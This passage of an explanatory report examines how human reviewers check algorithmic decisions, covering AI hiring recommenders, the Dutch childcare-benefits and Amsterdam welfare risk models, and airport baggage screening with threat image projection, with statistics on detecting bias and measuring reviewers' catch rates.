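Wilson and colleagues' intervention was an implicit association test, a disputed measure of unconscious prejudice that some employers use in bias training. People sort words and pictures by pressing keys, and the program measures whether they respond faster when, say, white faces share a key with high-status words. Half the participants took the test before choosing candidates and half afterwards.

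People who took the test first tended to make less stereotyped choices. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates was about 13 percentage points higher. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between particular groups was, so the 13-point difference is at best a trend. Test scores did not predict people's choices, which suggests that any benefit came from thinking about stereotypes just beforehand.

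The test also seems to have changed how people treated different jobs rather than how closely they followed the AI, since the researchers report no significant interaction between the test and the recommendations. If an AI favoured Black candidates for senior posts, the same training could push reviewers further towards its bias. An employer might reasonably try such training but should not rely on it as a safeguard.

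### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Working recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did better. They search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they may use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from a 27-month period. Kaya works for Jobindex.

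The study measured gender fairness with a parity ratio, which is the share of available women whom recruiters contacted divided by the share of available men whom they contacted. If recruiters contact 7% of the women and 10% of the men, the ratio is 0.7. A ratio of 1 means they contact women and men at the same rate.

| Candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions, without review | 0.699 |
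| Suggestions that recruiters chose to contact | 0.791 |
| Manual search, with the AI's list skipped | 0.813 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters used the list and then searched | 0.854 |

When recruiters shortlisted candidates from the AI's list, the results were fairer than the list alone and slightly less fair than manual search, though the second difference is small enough to be due to chance. The list's top suggestions for those vacancies had a ratio of 0.710, so the recruiters' checking closed a little over a quarter of the gap to parity.

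The complete process, with the list first and a manual search afterwards, had the best ratio. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts". The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because recruiters chose when to use the list. The AI's own suggestions had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters used the list and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 where they didn't. The two sets of vacancies therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter acted, and by only 0.04 in the final results.

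It is also unclear how recruiters made the list fairer, since the company hides candidates' names, photographs and gender. They may have picked up hints from the CVs or judged qualifications better than the AI did. Ratios rose at each stage as recruiters paid closer attention, from the CVs they saw to those they opened and then to the people they contacted. That fits the idea that closer attention reduces bias but doesn't prove it.

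The mix of vacancies explains some of the shortfall, because the ratio compares the candidates contacted with everyone in the database. But when Kaya and Bogers compared candidates within each of 87 job categories, men were still over-represented in 85% of the categories. Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in fairness, so retraining or removing a few unusually biased recruiters would have changed little.

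### When the machine is too harsh

Reviewers may also correct some kinds of machine error less readily than others. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so teachers could easily work out the fair grade. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers told teachers that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an algorithm.

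The outcome measured, the "grading fairness gap", is the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who gives 6 when the fair grade is 8 has a gap of 2. The gap shows how much of an error remains after review and does not compare groups of pupils.

When the suggestion was too harsh, the average gap was 1.38 points among teachers who thought a colleague had made it and 1.58 among those who thought an algorithm had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points (22%) larger with the algorithm. When the suggestion was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues propose that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, but they asked about competence only after the grading, so this explanation is tentative.

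The finding matters for group disparity if a classifier is too harsh more often with one group. Suppose it deducts three points too many on 10% of group A's exercises and 30% of group B's. Before review, group B loses an average of 0.6 points more per exercise than group A. If teachers leave 1.58 points of each error in place, the difference falls to 0.32, and if they believe a colleague gave the grades, it falls to 0.28. Review reduces the disparity in both cases, but about half of it remains even with the answers marked on the page. Wrongly rejecting a job application is a similar harsh error, and recruiters have no such checklist.

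### Why a reviewer cannot see a disparity in single cases

A reviewer cannot detect a disparity from a single file, because a disparity is a difference between the rates for two groups. A rejected woman's application may contain a good reason for the rejection, such as a gap in her experience. To detect the bias, the recruiter would have to know how often the system recommended men with the same gap. A reviewer could check a thousand rejections, find each one defensible, and still approve a system that treats men and women differently in borderline cases.

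Simple statistics give the number of cases an auditor would need. Suppose the selection rate is about p, and the auditor counts n cases from each of two groups. By chance, the difference between the two observed rates will vary with a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

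n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d².

With a selection rate of 50% and a difference of 5 percentage points, n is 16 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 1,600 cases per group.

| True difference, around a 50% rate | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 10,000 |

No reviewer can compare 3,200 decisions from memory. A reviewer who relies on a general impression of the last 50 men and 50 women would do little better than guess. If the true difference were 5 points, the disadvantaged group would appear to do as well or better about a third of the time.

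A single reviewer may well handle enough cases to reveal a bias and still not notice it. Jobindex recruiters view about 106 CVs per vacancy and contact about 23 people. At that rate, detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in contact rates between two groups takes about 1,100 CVs from each, or about 21 vacancies for one recruiter. But the recruiter keeps no tally and cannot see anyone's gender. A program with access to the records could calculate the difference in seconds.

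Auditing decisions about a small group requires a much larger pool of applications. If the group makes up 5% of applicants, the auditor needs about 825 of its members and 15,700 others, or some 16,500 applications. Few individual reviewers would see that many, and having too few cases per person also made it hard to judge individual caseworkers' overrides. The numbers should be even higher in practice because decisions about candidates for the same vacancy influence one another.

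### Requirements for a system that recommends people

The provider should test the classifier for disparity before any reviewer sees its output. One method is to submit the same CV several times, changing only the name or other signs of group membership. Any consistent change in score then comes from those signs, and the test needs far fewer cases than a comparison of selection rates. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, tested systems directly in a simulation and found significant racial and gender discrimination. Black men fared especially badly, so the test should cover combinations of race and gender.

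Changing names will not expose every bias. A classifier may penalise career breaks, which are more common among women, without using gender. The provider therefore also needs to compare selection rates among real applicants with similar qualifications, using at least the numbers in the table. The contract should state the largest difference it allows. Under a common American rule of thumb, one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. This is too loose to be the only limit, because rates of 47.5% and 52.5% would pass with a ratio of 90%.

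Testing first also directs effort to where it can do the most good. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the American experiment, said she did not want to leave all the responsibility to the people who use AI, and that the scientists who build such systems must work to reduce the systems' biases.

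The nationality bias in the European experiment showed that a fair classifier does not guarantee fair decisions. The deployer should therefore monitor outcomes by group across all reviewers. The full report on that experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends that any policy requiring tests of an AI system also require tests of the decisions people make with it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for this monitoring to be continuous.

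Jobindex's records are a useful model because they show separately which candidates the AI suggested and which ones recruiters viewed, opened and contacted. With rates for each stage, a deployer can tell whether a disparity comes from the classifier or from the reviewers. As with bail scores, the deployer should also withhold the AI's advice in some cases for comparison. The European researchers needed that comparison to learn that their participants favoured women without the AI's advice and that the generic system reversed this.

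Monitoring for bias requires data on group membership that reviewers should not see. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 to protect them from bias, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names. This worked well for gender in Denmark, but names are less reliable for inferring ethnicity. A better system collects data on group membership separately, with the applicant's agreement, and gives only the auditor access.

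Finally, the deployer should give a named person the power to suspend the system. Reviewers who see themselves as representing their employer are unlikely to stop a system that the employer bought, and a manager with vacancies to fill has a reason to keep it running. The person should therefore not report to that manager, and should have a written rule for when to act. The rule has to allow for chance, because someone who checks a fair system every month at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring the same result two months in a row would prevent most false alarms but delay the response to a real problem.

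Suspending the system also requires enough staff to search or review by hand. The manual process may have its own bias. At Jobindex, withdrawing the AI's list would send recruiters back to manual search, which had a lower parity ratio than the list and search together. If the problem affects only some kinds of job, suspending the system for those jobs may be enough.

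## Dutch welfare risk models and the officials who checked their flags

Officials at the Dutch tax authority checked childcare-benefit claims that a risk model had flagged, but nobody told them the reasons for the flags. Amsterdam later built a model to screen welfare applications and planned fairness tests, explainable scores and human investigators from the start, but it abandoned the model after a three-month pilot.

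### The childcare benefits model

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for high earners to 96% for some families on low incomes. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data-protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so honest parents can end up owing money.

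In 2013, the tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to monitor these claims. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model's developers compared correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and added these into a risk score. The more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official.

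One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher scores. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejects this, because a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship still separates people by nationality.

The tax authority suspended payments as soon as the model selected a parent. A low-income family with childcare bills of €1,000 a month could therefore lose €960 a month before anyone had reviewed their application. The official who reviewed it had no information about why its score was high, so could not discount the part of the score that came from nationality, but could still demand more evidence and label the parent a fraudster. Parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer.

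### How much of the scandal came from the model

Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud, and the scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives an algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal. Amnesty, which studied the model in detail, calls the model a "small but important" aspect. Amnesty's description fits the evidence better, because the harshest consequences came from rules that applied regardless of how a family had come under suspicion.

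A missing signature or a late contribution was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything a family had received. Poorer families had received more, so they owed more. If a parent had been labelled a fraudster and owed over €3,000, the tax authority presumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let them repay in instalments. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak accusations.

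Officials also looked for fraud manually, without a risk model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they used a database query to find all 6,047 applicants with that nationality and investigated them. More than 97% of these applicants came under suspicion only because they shared a nationality with the people in the alert.

The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, opened its investigation after a tip-off in April 2017, according to one of its later decisions. In July 2020 it found that the tax authority's use of nationality was discriminatory, but it could not establish racial discrimination, the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Amnesty called the model racial profiling, arguing that nationality can be an element of ethnicity. On either view, the developers should have left nationality out. But a model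 without it would still have sent parents who made trivial mistakes into the same harsh procedure.

### A flag without a reason

An official who knows the reason for a flag can check whether the flag is right. When a parent is flagged for claiming more hours than the nursery is open, the official can compare the two figures and close the case if the flag is wrong. Without a reason, the official can only search the whole file for problems, and a thorough search often finds one.

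If a claim has to meet 20 requirements and an honest parent has an independent 2% chance of getting each one wrong, about 33% of files (1 − 0.98²⁰) will contain at least one mistake. Officials would then confirm about a third of the flags even if the model had picked the files at random.

Confirmed flags can then become training data. In the table's invented example, lapses are equally common in both groups, but the model flags non-Dutch applicants twice as often.

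| Per 10,000 applications | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a lapse | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Files the model flags | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Lapses officials find in flagged files | 330 | 660 |
| Lapse rate in the records, if unflagged files count as correct | 3.3% | 6.6% |

A model retrained on these records will treat nationality as a predictor of lapses. If it flags each group in proportion to the recorded rates, the next set of records will show the same two-to-one ratio. Officials cannot break this loop by checking carefully, because every lapse they found was real. A developer could find the problem by looking only at the files officials had checked, where the lapse rate is 33% in both groups. Amnesty describes the Dutch model as self-learning, which exposed it to this loop but does not prove that the weight on nationality grew.

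### What Amsterdam planned

Amsterdam wanted its model, Smart Check, to send fewer welfare applicants to investigators while increasing the share of investigations that ended in rejection. It also wanted the model to outperform caseworkers and to avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the methods of a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists code and documents, and ran their tests on personal data that it could not legally share. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, some figures differed from those it had published, but the overall findings were the same.

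Smart Check took over the first screening from staff, who had looked for applications with mistakes and passed them to an investigator. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* lists addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier welfare claims among the data Smart Check used. The model's 15 features did not include gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that other features could act as stand-ins for them.

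The city chose an explainable boosting machine. This kind of model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the contributions from the curves, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. An analyst can therefore see how much each feature raised or lowered a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

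The training data came from past investigations, so the model could learn any bias in the old process. The city admitted that the label its staff used, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, but staff normally flagged only about 7% of people.

That mismatch makes the scores misleading. The standard correction converts a score to odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the real odds of a positive case to the odds in the training data. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If half the training cases were positive and 7% of real ones are, the corrected odds are 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.096, a probability of about 9%. For flagged applications to have at least a 56% chance of deserving investigation, the threshold would have to be about 0.94. These figures are rough because the 7% is the share that staff flagged,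 and they may have flagged the wrong people.

### The first bias and the correction

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The existing manual process, by contrast, wrongly selected women more often than men, and apparently Dutch applicants more often than others.

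Whether a model is biased, and against whom, depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

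The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure, because a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated, so all groups should bear that burden equally.

The drawback of that choice is that if the model flags one group more often, the groups can be equal on the city's measure only if a smaller share of that group's flags are wrong. This is because the share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong (for non-Dutch applicants, 0.530 × 0.333 = 0.177).

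A more accurate model can reduce several measures of bias at once, even when the groups differ in the share of people who merit investigation. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that, with such groups, reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. The table implies that, in the city's judgement, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation. A perfect model would flag exactly those people, which would eliminate wrongful flags and also narrow the gap in flag rates from 18 percentage points to 13. Adjusting a model that makes as many mistakes as this one mostly moves the mistakes from one group to another.

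The city made such an adjustment by reweighting the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and staff labelled 60 of the non-Western applicants and 40 of the Western ones investigation-worthy. The developer gives each of those 60 a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each of those 40 a weight of 50/40, or 1.25. People without the label get the opposite adjustment, 1.25 for non-Western applicants and 0.83 for Western ones. Half of each group's total weight now belongs to people with the label, so nationality no longer predicts the label. Features that stand in for nationality therefore become less useful to the model.

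The city corrected only for nationality. Reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city ran the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and this time a flag led to a real investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were also wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch applicants. The number of investigations mostly rose, but investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the manual process. In late November, the city announced it was shelving the project.

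The low threshold probably explains the excess of flags, and the city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The correction fitted past cases, and new applicants may have differed from them. Some of the difference between men and women may also have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of men and 24.4% of women, a pilot would need about 1,400 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smart Check had also completely replaced manual screening, so the city had no current staff results to compare it with.

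### Did the safeguards fail?

According to the MIT Technology Review article on the project, which the Pulitzer Center republished, the city followed emerging best practice and spent a great deal of time and money, but the system was neither fair nor effective. Another excerpt, on the 1619 Education site, contrasts two views of Smart Check. De Koning, who worked on the project, considered it progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while de Zwart, a critic, considered it a risk to people's rights that no technical adjustment could remove.

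There is a good case that the design requirements worked. Fairness tests exposed the first bias while flags still had no consequences, and the new one during a three-month pilot, and the city then stopped using the model. The childcare model, by contrast, had run for years before the regulator established that its use of nationality was discriminatory.

But the tests detected bias without showing how to remove it, and the last detection harmed real applicants, whom investigators looked into during the pilot after the model had wrongly flagged them. The city could have avoided this harm by running the corrected model in the background on new applications while staff continued to screen them, and by having investigators check the model's choices without contacting anyone. This would have let the city compare the model with its staff and given it an early warning of the reversed bias.

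Human review in Amsterdam also has a limit that no training can fix, because the investigation itself does much of the harm of a false positive. In breast screening, by contrast, a second look at a flagged image does the woman little harm. Welfare investigators who clear every wrongly flagged applicant have a perfect catch rate, but those applicants have still had to hand over bank statements or receive a visit. If the model wrongly flags more women, more innocent women go through this, however fair the investigators are.

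De Zwart's objection is strongest where the model learns from subjective labels, since reweighting cannot reveal who deserved investigation. The pilot does not show whether a better-trained model would have been acceptable. Smart Check failed on effectiveness as well as fairness, so the city never had to decide what to do with a model that found more errors but distributed its mistakes unequally. The broader dispute continues, and in May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

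### The regulator's advice to designers and assessors

The regulator's final guidance on meaningful human intervention, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), was published in July 2025 and groups its advice under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The consultation version from March, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), separates the "designers", who set up the review, from the "assessors", who carry it out. This distinction matters because the official in the childcare case could not have made up for information the designers had left off the screen.

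The draft advises designers to think about what an assessor sees first, because a red risk score or the words "potential fraudster" can anchor the assessor's later judgment. The system could instead show the type of risk, such as theft or vandalism, without a score. Designers can also add randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, have assessors judge some cases without the algorithm, and insert misleading outputs to test whether assessors notice.

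Assessors need to be free to use facts the algorithm lacks. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look suspicious, and an address field may be blank because the person's address is protected. Assessors also need to be able to disagree with the algorithm safely. In a Polish employment service, staff read in a handbook that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. They rarely corrected the algorithm. Auditors need overrides to be logged, but logging can discourage staff from making them unless they know who will read the log and why.

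The guidance sets no thresholds that human review must meet. The draft consists largely of questions, such as how much time assessors have, and states that it is not a checklist. It also leaves open whether an organisation should use an algorithm for the decision. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that respondents to the consultation asked what counts as a "decision" and when one affects a person "significantly". The final version does not answer either question. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final guidance calls for monitoring through measures that include override rates. An override rate alone cannot distinguish good review from bad.

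Stricter conditions apply to the tax authority. In *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a letter, the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says a public body may select people by automated risk assessment without a specific law only if it meets certain conditions. It must address the risk of discrimination beforehand and check for it periodically. Selection must have no significant consequences until a person has carried out a meaningful review, and people must be able to know that the selection takes place. The childcare model would have failed the condition on consequences from the start, because payments stopped before the review.

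The same annexes show that the tax authority could demonstrate little of this. It used more than 100 selection tools, only a few of which had involved machine learning. Staff had based the criteria for 40% of the tools on general experience and had tested very few of the tools for bias. The tax authority reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them, but the regulator told it to find out whether that intervention was meaningful. The regulator asked for a plan by 1 December 2025.

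### Requirements for a system that selects people for investigation

Every flag should come with a reason that the reviewer can check, such as "the declared rent is higher than the declared income". A list of feature contributions is not enough, even from an explainable model, because a statement like "household size raised the score by 0.2" gives an investigator nothing to verify. If the provider cannot express the main contributions as checkable reasons, the model is probably flagging a type of person rather than a problem in the file.

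The reviewer should first check the stated reason for the flag, using only the file, and close the flag if the reason is wrong. Payments should continue in the meantime. Closing the flag at that point prevents a search for any small lapse, but it means missing some real errors unrelated to the flag. Since explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong outputs, the provider should test reviewers with some false reasons before launch.

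The system can use the risk score to order the queue without showing it to the reviewer. Once an application is over the threshold and the reviewer has a reason to check it, seeing the score may only anchor their judgment. A badly calibrated score is worse, because a reviewer could read 0.56 as a 56% chance when the actual chance might be 9%. The deployer can run a trial that shows the score to a random half of reviewers, then keep it hidden unless those reviewers make better decisions than the rest.

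Reviewers should also check a random sample of applications that the model did not flag. If they find problems in 33% of flagged files and 33% of the random ones, the model is no better than random selection at finding problems. These checks also measure how many problems the model misses and give developers training cases that earlier flags did not select. If 7% of unflagged applications have problems, a random sample of 500 would estimate that rate to within about 2 percentage points, though comparing groups would require many more files.

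The comparison works only if reviewers search flagged and unflagged applications equally thoroughly. For this sample, the system should therefore mix the two and hide the reasons for the flags. Reviewers should work from records the city already holds, so that nobody has to attend an interview because of a random draw.

*Stopping criteria.* Before launch, the deployer should write down the results that would end the project. Amsterdam could have used its own aims as criteria and stopped if the number of investigations did not fall, or if the share that found a problem did not rise by a stated amount. The deployer should also specify the largest acceptable disparity, how it will be measured, and which groups will be compared, including groups that the developers did not correct for. The deployer can randomly assign some applications to the manual process throughout the pilot to keep a comparison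 available.

A model that fails the test should return to silent running on new applications. The criteria should also limit how many corrected versions the developers may submit, because repeated attempts raise the chance of a lucky pass. If an unfair model has a 20% chance of passing a small test, the chance that at least one of three such versions passes is 49%. Each version therefore needs a fresh sample of cases, large enough to make a lucky pass unlikely.

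Approval should also expire on a fixed date, even if the model passes, so that a tool stops being used unless someone produces new evidence for keeping it. The oldest selection tool the regulator found in use at the tax authority dates from 1994 or 1995, and for more than 15% of the tools nobody could give a starting year.

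## Airport baggage screening: keeping reviewers alert and measuring what they catch

Airports continually measure how well security officers review X-ray images of passengers' bags. They insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images and record whether the officer notices them. By contrast, the Dutch tax authority could not show that its officials' checks were meaningful, and the laboratory that tested the British police software did not include the operators who check its results in its tests.

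### Officers and explosives-detection software

An officer at a checkpoint looks at the X-ray image of each cabin bag, often with a 15-second limit. At some airports, software also examines the image and draws a frame around anything that might be explosive. The officer clears this alarm or sends the bag to a colleague, who opens it or tests it for traces of explosive.

Most alarms are false. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) gives a detection rate of 75% to 90% and a false-alarm rate of 6% to 20% for one common class of machine. If a machine wrongly alarms on 10% of harmless bags, and one bag in a million contains a bomb, a million bags would produce about 100,000 false alarms and at most one true alarm. An officer who cleared every alarm without looking would therefore almost always be right.

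Officers start to disregard alarms that are often false. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* describes an experiment in which the software wrongly flagged 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were correct. Officers ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets. At a real checkpoint, far fewer than 30% of alarms are correct.

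An airport can avoid this by sending every alarmed bag for a further search. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, this rule led to better detection than letting officers clear alarms on screen, but also to slightly more false alarms.

A false alarm can also draw attention away from a real threat in the same bag. Huegli and colleagues analysed the decisions of 99 officers who worked with simulated software that looked only for explosives. Some officers saw false alarms only on harmless bags. Others saw some or all of them on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and their miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher. They may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the false alarm.

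The officers did much better when the software missed a bomb. The software marked 75% of the bombs and the officers found 90% to 93%, so they must have spotted at least 60% of the bombs it missed. However, 24% of the images contained a threat, and Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced frames to do more harm in real work, where threats are much rarer.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues brought it to wide attention in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with artificial baggage images in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

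Reviewers are most likely to miss very rare items. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

Trained officers show the effect too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports a test in which officers searched five sets of bags, with threats common only in the fourth. They detected threats better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

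*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible causes of the effect. People may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or look less towards features typical of a target. Demanding stronger evidence is the wrong response at an airport, where a missed bomb does far more harm than a needless bag search.

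For someone who reviews a classifier, the rare target is the classifier's mistake. If the prevalence effect applies here as it does in visual search, reviewers will catch a smaller share of mistakes as the classifier becomes more accurate. At the same time, greater accuracy raises the ratio of catch rate to wrongful override rate that reviewers need to correct as many errors as they introduce.

According to Becker and colleagues, researchers have tried filming people as they search, making them wait before answering, and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, but none of these removed the effect. Adding a second searcher has had mixed results.

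### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection (TIP) adds fictional threats to X-ray images of real bags so that screeners see threats more often. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe the system at a European airport. Each type of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 threat pictures, with each weapon or bomb shown from four angles. For about 2.9% of bags, the system chose a picture at random and projected it at a random position in the bag's image.

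An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it projected one. If it did, the officer inspects the same bag again without the projection, since the bag may also contain a real threat. If it did not, a colleague searches the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that when an officer fails to respond to a projected threat in time, a message reports the miss.

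The system records every hit and miss, and the airport calculates each officer's hit rate, usually over six months. EU rules require extra training for officers whose hit rate falls below a set level. Some airports also reward or penalise officers for their scores.

### Whether the projections improve detection

Becker and colleagues tested the principle on students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. Adding 50 test displays that always contained a T, followed by feedback, made students better at finding it in the ordinary displays, with almost no extra false alarms.

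In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every test display contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they saw most often in tests, which may explain why the benefit didn't carry over. An airport that projected only images of guns might therefore not improve the detection of bombs.

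Students improved without feedback, but only on the letter that appeared in 80% of the tests. Feedback helped them improve a little on the letter that appeared in the other 20% as well.

The evidence from realistic tasks is less clear. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted TIP detected more threats than airports that had not, though these airports may differ in other ways. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets with feedback also raised false alarms in earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. In a simulated breast-screening task, inserted test images did not improve sensitivity over double screening, a demanding comparison because a second reader costs much more than a few test images.

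### What an officer's score measures

A hit rate depends partly on luck, because some projections are much harder to see than others. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers over four years to find out how many projections an officer must see to get a fair score. They measured reliability, the share of the variation between officers' scores that reflects real differences in ability.

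| Reliability | Projections needed, first half-year | Projections needed, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers follow a standard formula. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Going from 93 projections to 159 makes k about 1.71, which raises reliability from 0.7 to 0.8.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. Officers saw an average of 345 projections per half-year, which is usually enough to reach 0.8 but not 0.9.

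The requirement doubled because hit rates rose to about 90% and officers' scores bunched near the top. Officers may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

Buser and colleagues checked TIP scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers with higher TIP scores also did better in these tests, but the detection rate for real items was only 79%, lower than for projections. A TIP score is therefore better for comparing officers, or tracking them over time, than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

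Some of the difference may come from projections that look wrong, such as a bomb that appears to pass through the heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one projection in six. They estimate that removing projections that lay at an odd angle to the other objects would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Flaws were rarer in packed bags (7%) than among loose items in a tray (45%), so an airport can avoid most of them by projecting into packed bags rather than trays.

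This type of TIP measures only misses, so an officer who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%. The system that Buser and colleagues studied could not produce a usable false-alarm rate.

### Seeded test cases for other classifiers

The same method can test the reviewers of a fraud model or a medical classifier. The deployer takes a closed case with a known answer, attaches a wrong output and places it in the ordinary queue. After the reviewer decides, the system records the decision, prevents it from taking effect and reveals that the case was a test.

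Some seeded cases should carry correct outputs. Wrong outputs are needed to measure the catch rate, and correct ones to measure the wrongful override rate. If every seeded output were wrong, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The wrong outputs should include both false negatives and false positives, since practice at finding one kind may not help reviewers find the other.

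If reviewers catch a share c of n seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is about 2√(c(1 − c)/n). With a true catch rate of 80% and 100 seeded errors, the margin is 2 × √(0.16/100), or 8 percentage points either way. If reviewers miss none, the true miss rate is probably below 3/n, by the same rule of thumb as in the police tests.

| Seeded errors | Margin if the true catch rate is 80% | Miss rate supported by no misses |
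|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 10 points | below 5% |
| 100 | about 8 points | below 3% |
| 400 | about 4 points | below 0.75% |

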